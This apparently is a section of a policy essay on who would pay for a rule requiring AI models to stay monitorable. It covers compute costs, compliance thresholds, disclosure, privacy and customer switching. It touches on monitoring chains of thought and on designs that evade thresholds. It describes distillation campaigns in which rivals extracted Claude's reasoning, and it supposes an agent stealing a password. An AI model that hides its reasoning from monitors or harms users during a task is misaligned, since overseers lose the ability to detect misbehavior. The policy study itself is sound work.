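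Developers have passed on at least some of their savings to customers. Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5.5 took less compute to run than its predecessor and was priced accordingly. But savings alone probably don't explain the largest price cut, OpenAI's 80% reduction for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient systems, while cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were adding pressure. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* mentions engineering work that cut the cost of running its models by 20%. OpenAI may have found other savings, but the gap between a 20% cost reduction and an 80% price cut suggests that Luna had been selling well above its running cost until rivals made that difficult.

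The most capable models have fewer close substitutes. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both launched in September at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. If a flagship model has one to three close rivals and the rule covers them all, the formula gives a price rise of 20 to 24 cents from the 30-cent tax. Customers would therefore pay most of the tax on these models, while developers would absorb more of it on cheap models that compete with uncovered ones. These estimates are rough because real models aren't identical.

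Customers might not notice the increase. At Vercel's average, a task that cost $1.00 in April would later have cost 43 cents. If the requirement had added 30% and developers had passed all of it on, the task would have cost 56 cents.

Some costs don't vary with sales. A team of evaluators, for example, costs the same whether the developer sells a thousand tasks or a billion, so it doesn't change the most profitable price. The developer's investors pay for it at first, but customers may pay later if the cost keeps new competitors out of the market.

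### Fixed costs and smaller developers

A fixed cost can be a heavy burden on small firms, as US accounting rules show. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404 of the act requires a public company's managers to assess the company's internal controls, which are procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor check the assessment.

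RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees for companies that filed these reports in 2004. Fees were 1.14% of revenue at companies worth less than $75 million and 0.13% at those worth more than $1 billion. Small companies already paid proportionally more in 2003, when the figures were 0.64% and 0.07%. These shares nearly doubled for both groups, but the increase was half a percent of revenue for small companies and less than a tenth of a percent for large ones.

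Companies with a public float (the value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million could delay complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, found that the requirement made companies report their earnings more cautiously but also imposed real costs, and on balance lowered the market value of small firms.

Congress later made the exemption from the outside audit of controls permanent. The US Government Accountability Office's report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that when companies lost this exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. The exemption may have made accounts less reliable. In a sample of 100 corrections to published accounts, 73% of the exempt companies reported ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. Neither finding comes from a representative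 sample, and exempt companies may have had weaker controls simply because they were small.

A size threshold also gives companies a reason to stay under it. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies did so after Sarbanes-Oxley. In their study, companies under the $75 million threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than somewhat larger ones. The smaller companies also announced more bad news in the quarter when regulators measured their size, which would have lowered their share price and therefore their measured size.

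Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used this kind of avoidance to estimate what the rules cost. If companies accept a loss to stay below a threshold, the rules above it must cost them at least as much. They estimated that various disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company a total of 4.1% of its market value. They also estimated that the median company spent 0.3% of its annual operating earnings on enhanced disclosure alone, and 2.1% on disclosure and internal controls combined.

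The two studies differ on how much harm the avoidance did. Ewens and colleagues compared companies just above and just below three thresholds, in years with and without the rules. The companies below the line had borrowed more, which let them reduce their shareholders' stake without cutting investment. This comparison is narrower than Gao and colleagues', so other differences between small and large companies are less likely to distort the result. The avoidance may therefore have changed companies' finances more than their businesses.

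### Where to put the threshold

Fixed compliance costs would hardly affect the leading AI developers because they are so large. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 4% for one that takes in $500 million, the level above which the main duties in California's SB 53 apply. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would have to spend 40% of it.

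An exemption for developers with revenue below $500 million would protect the start-up, but it would leave developers slightly above the line worse off than those just below it. If a developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it would have to reach $550 million to recover the $20 million cost. A company that doubled its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, so few successful developers would hold back their growth to avoid the rule.

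A threshold based on training compute could do more damage, because a developer can avoid it by choosing a more efficient design. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer needs 1.1 × 10^26 to reach its target with an ordinary architecture. A looped design that needed 15% less would take about 0.94 × 10^26 and fall below the threshold, so the rule would give developers a reason to use the kind of design it was meant to control.

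Compute thresholds also become less reliable over time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, and that falling prices will bring cheaper training runs above that threshold. Reasoning models have also weakened the link between training compute and capability. Some recent proposals therefore count everything a company spends on AI research or compute, including the cost of running its models. A spending threshold suits a monitorability rule better, because a developer couldn't escape the rule by shifting compute from training to use, and the rule could also cover its internal models.

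Some of the costs would reach organizations that the rule exempts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act suddenly increased public companies' demand for a limited supply of auditors. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that increases in audit fees then more than doubled for nonprofits, which the act didn't cover, and that private companies made 12% less use of audited or reviewed accounts when borrowing from banks. AI evaluators are already scarce, so a new legal duty could likewise make it harder for a hospital or a small developer to hire them. Phasing in the duty would give evaluators time to train more staff.

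### Whether AI can do the compliance work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI progress will make regulation cheaper. AI agents could run safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. This would help small developers most, since they have the least revenue to cover the cost of a compliance department.

AI could do much of the work that a monitorability rule would require. An AI system could rate the legibility of thousands of chains of thought overnight or repeat a monitoring test whenever the developer changed its model. But AI can't replace a confidential interview with an engineer or shorten a waiting period set by law. Automating the paperwork also wouldn't remove the monitorability tax, because a less efficient design would still use more compute. If $8 million of the $20 million in compliance costs went to tests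 and reports, and AI cut that part by 75%, the developer would still pay $14 million as well as the tax.

The paper also proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do enough of the compliance work cheaply. That seems reasonable for a duty to file long reports, but it is riskier for a rule about architecture, because developers might commit to opaque designs while waiting for the trigger. The AI systems that made compliance cheap might also be harder to monitor, and an inspector would then have to trust their reports on similar models. Simple disclosures, such as opaque serial depth, already take so little work to produce that they don't need a trigger.

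### What rivals could learn

A leading developer could lose much more from the information its paperwork reveals than from preparing the paperwork. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its models to copy the models' abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

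Some of this copying targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step, which produced training data in bulk. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with more than 13 million exchanges, and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

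Anthropic has a commercial interest in protecting its models and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, so its account is not neutral. But companies wouldn't go to this much trouble to copy something worthless. If a law made developers publish the raw reasoning from all their models' work, rivals could collect it without fraudulent accounts, and developers would have fewer ways to stop them. The copying happened without any such law, so only additional copying could be attributed to the rule.

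Evaluating a model takes far less text than copying it. A sample of 10,000 transcripts would be less than 0.1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, but about 7% of the number in DeepSeek's smaller campaign. A leaked sample could therefore be useful to a rival, especially if it covered the hardest tasks, but it would be a poor substitute for access to the model.

Architecture is different because a rival may need only one idea to copy it. Suppose a new design saves its inventor $1 billion a year. If the details leak, rivals can make the same saving, and competition may lead them to pass it on to customers. In most industries, society would gain from the spread of a cheaper method, but this one might make models harder to monitor, so publishing it could spread the problem. A regulator therefore has a reason, apart from protecting the developer's profits, to publish a depth figure and keep the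 design secret.

The best evidence on how disclosure affects innovation comes from ordinary European companies. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used differences between European countries in how small a company must be to avoid publishing full accounts. Requiring another 10% of an industry's companies to report was associated with a 5% fall in the share that innovated, for example from 40 in every 100 companies to 38. The industry's total spending on innovation didn't fall, because a few companies, mostly large ones, spent more.

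The pattern suggests that small companies revealed profitable niches to larger competitors. Reporting was associated with lower profit margins and fewer innovations developed by the companies themselves, but not with fewer imitations. After Germany began to enforce its reporting rules seriously in 2007, total innovation spending fell in the affected local markets. The decline came mainly from niches with only one or two companies, where few others could learn from the reports.

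It's hard to say how far this applies to AI. The European companies published financial accounts, not technical details. The largest companies already had to report everywhere, which may be one reason innovation shifted toward them. Leading AI developers are also large and already study one another closely. A start-up with one unusual architecture is more like the German niche companies, and it could lose its whole advantage if it had to describe the design publicly.

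Reporting only to a regulator would avoid most of this cost, though leaks would still be possible. If a secret is worth $1 billion to a developer and has a 2% chance of leaking, the expected loss is $20 million, compared with up to $1 billion if the law required publication. Companies tell governments things they hide from rivals. For example, Breuer and colleagues took their main measures of innovation from a survey that companies answer in confidence.

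If scores were kept confidential, customers couldn't use them to compare models, and developers would lose the reassurance that public scores can give them about their rivals. A regulator could recover some of these benefits by publishing scores, depth figures and its own conclusions, while keeping raw reasoning and designs confidential. The developer would still reveal some commercially valuable information to competitors, but mainly information that helps the public judge its models.

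### Users' private data

A model's reasoning often repeats what a user has told it. An agent that arranges an employee's medical leave might write the diagnosis in its chain of thought, along with guesses about things the employee never stated, such as how long the illness will last. If evaluators read reasoning from real use, some people's private information will be exposed without their having any say.

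Sampling would expose few records. If an inspector drew 300 runs from 10 million, each would have a 0.003% chance of selection. Storage is the greater danger, because the developer would have to keep all 10 million records until the inspector drew the sample, and a thief could steal them all. The requirement would add less risk where developers already store these records for their own monitoring.

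A regulator could use invented tasks for most tests, since these contain no private data. The regulator could take a daily sample to check how a developer monitors real use, and let the developer delete the rest. Software could also remove names and account numbers before anyone read the text. But if an agent had stolen a customer's password, a filter that deleted passwords might delete the evidence.

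### Customers who leave

Customers can avoid the tax by moving to a model the rule doesn't cover. In August, Senator Gillibrand and four other senators warned in a letter that unpredictable US restrictions were encouraging a move to Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. The senators wrote that the share price of one Chinese developer had roughly doubled after the suspension.

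A share price reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many customers switched. The senators objected to sudden, secret decisions about access and asked for clear public standards, which a monitorability rule could provide. A customer may accept a predictable 10% price increase more readily than the risk of losing a model overnight.

Price matters more for cheap models. At the list prices Woolf gives, a task with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost 15 cents with GPT-6 Luna, released in September, and about 17 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash at its April price. A 30% tax would raise Luna's price to almost 20 cents if the developer passed all of it on to customers, making DeepSeek the cheaper choice. This comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens and do the job equally well. A rule limited to the most capable models would not affect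 Luna's price, and customers have fewer alternatives to the models it would cover.

Switching wouldn't necessarily leave customers with a less monitorable model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw reasoning and examine its internals, and the open models measured so far have fairly low opaque serial depth. But many businesses wouldn't run a monitor, and no developer would be watching for misbehavior across all of them. A government could require large businesses and cloud providers to monitor the agents they run, whoever made the model. It could also apply its rule to every developer that sells in its market, as the EU does, not only those based there.

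### What the public pays without a rule

Having no rule also creates risks, but no one bears the losses until something goes wrong, and they may then fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Kahn reports that many businesses were complaining about the cost of advanced models, so they would probably welcome a cheaper design even if it was harder to monitor.

Suppose a rule raised the cost of a billion tasks a year by 30 cents each, or $300 million in total. If it also reduced the yearly chance of an accident causing $20 billion of damage from 3% to 1%, it would prevent $400 million of expected harm and be worth the cost. If it reduced the chance only from 2% to 1%, it would prevent $200 million and not be worth it on these figures. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, so a legislator would have to decide how much to pay for protection of uncertain value. If customers ended up paying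 most of this cost, that wouldn't be a fault in the rule, because their own use of AI creates the risk.

| Cost | Who would probably bear it | Rule design that would shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute to run models | Mostly customers for flagship models; developers bear more where uncovered rivals compete | Covering every developer in the market moves more of it to customers |
| Evaluators, reports and other fixed costs | Developers' investors at first, with the heaviest burden on small developers | A spending-based threshold, or fees in proportion to revenue, moves it to large developers |
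| Scarcity of evaluators | Exempt organizations that also need them | Phasing in the duty and charging developers for evaluators' training moves it to developers |
| Copying of reasoning and designs | The developer that discloses them, while its rivals gain | Confidential reporting removes most of it, but leaves the public more dependent on the regulator |
| Exposure of private data | Users | Invented tasks and short storage periods move it to developers, as extra testing work |
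| Business lost to uncovered models | Covered developers | Duties on large users and cloud providers move part of it to those who switch |
| Undetected failures | The public, including people who never used the model | A binding rule moves part of it to developers and customers, as the cost of prevention |
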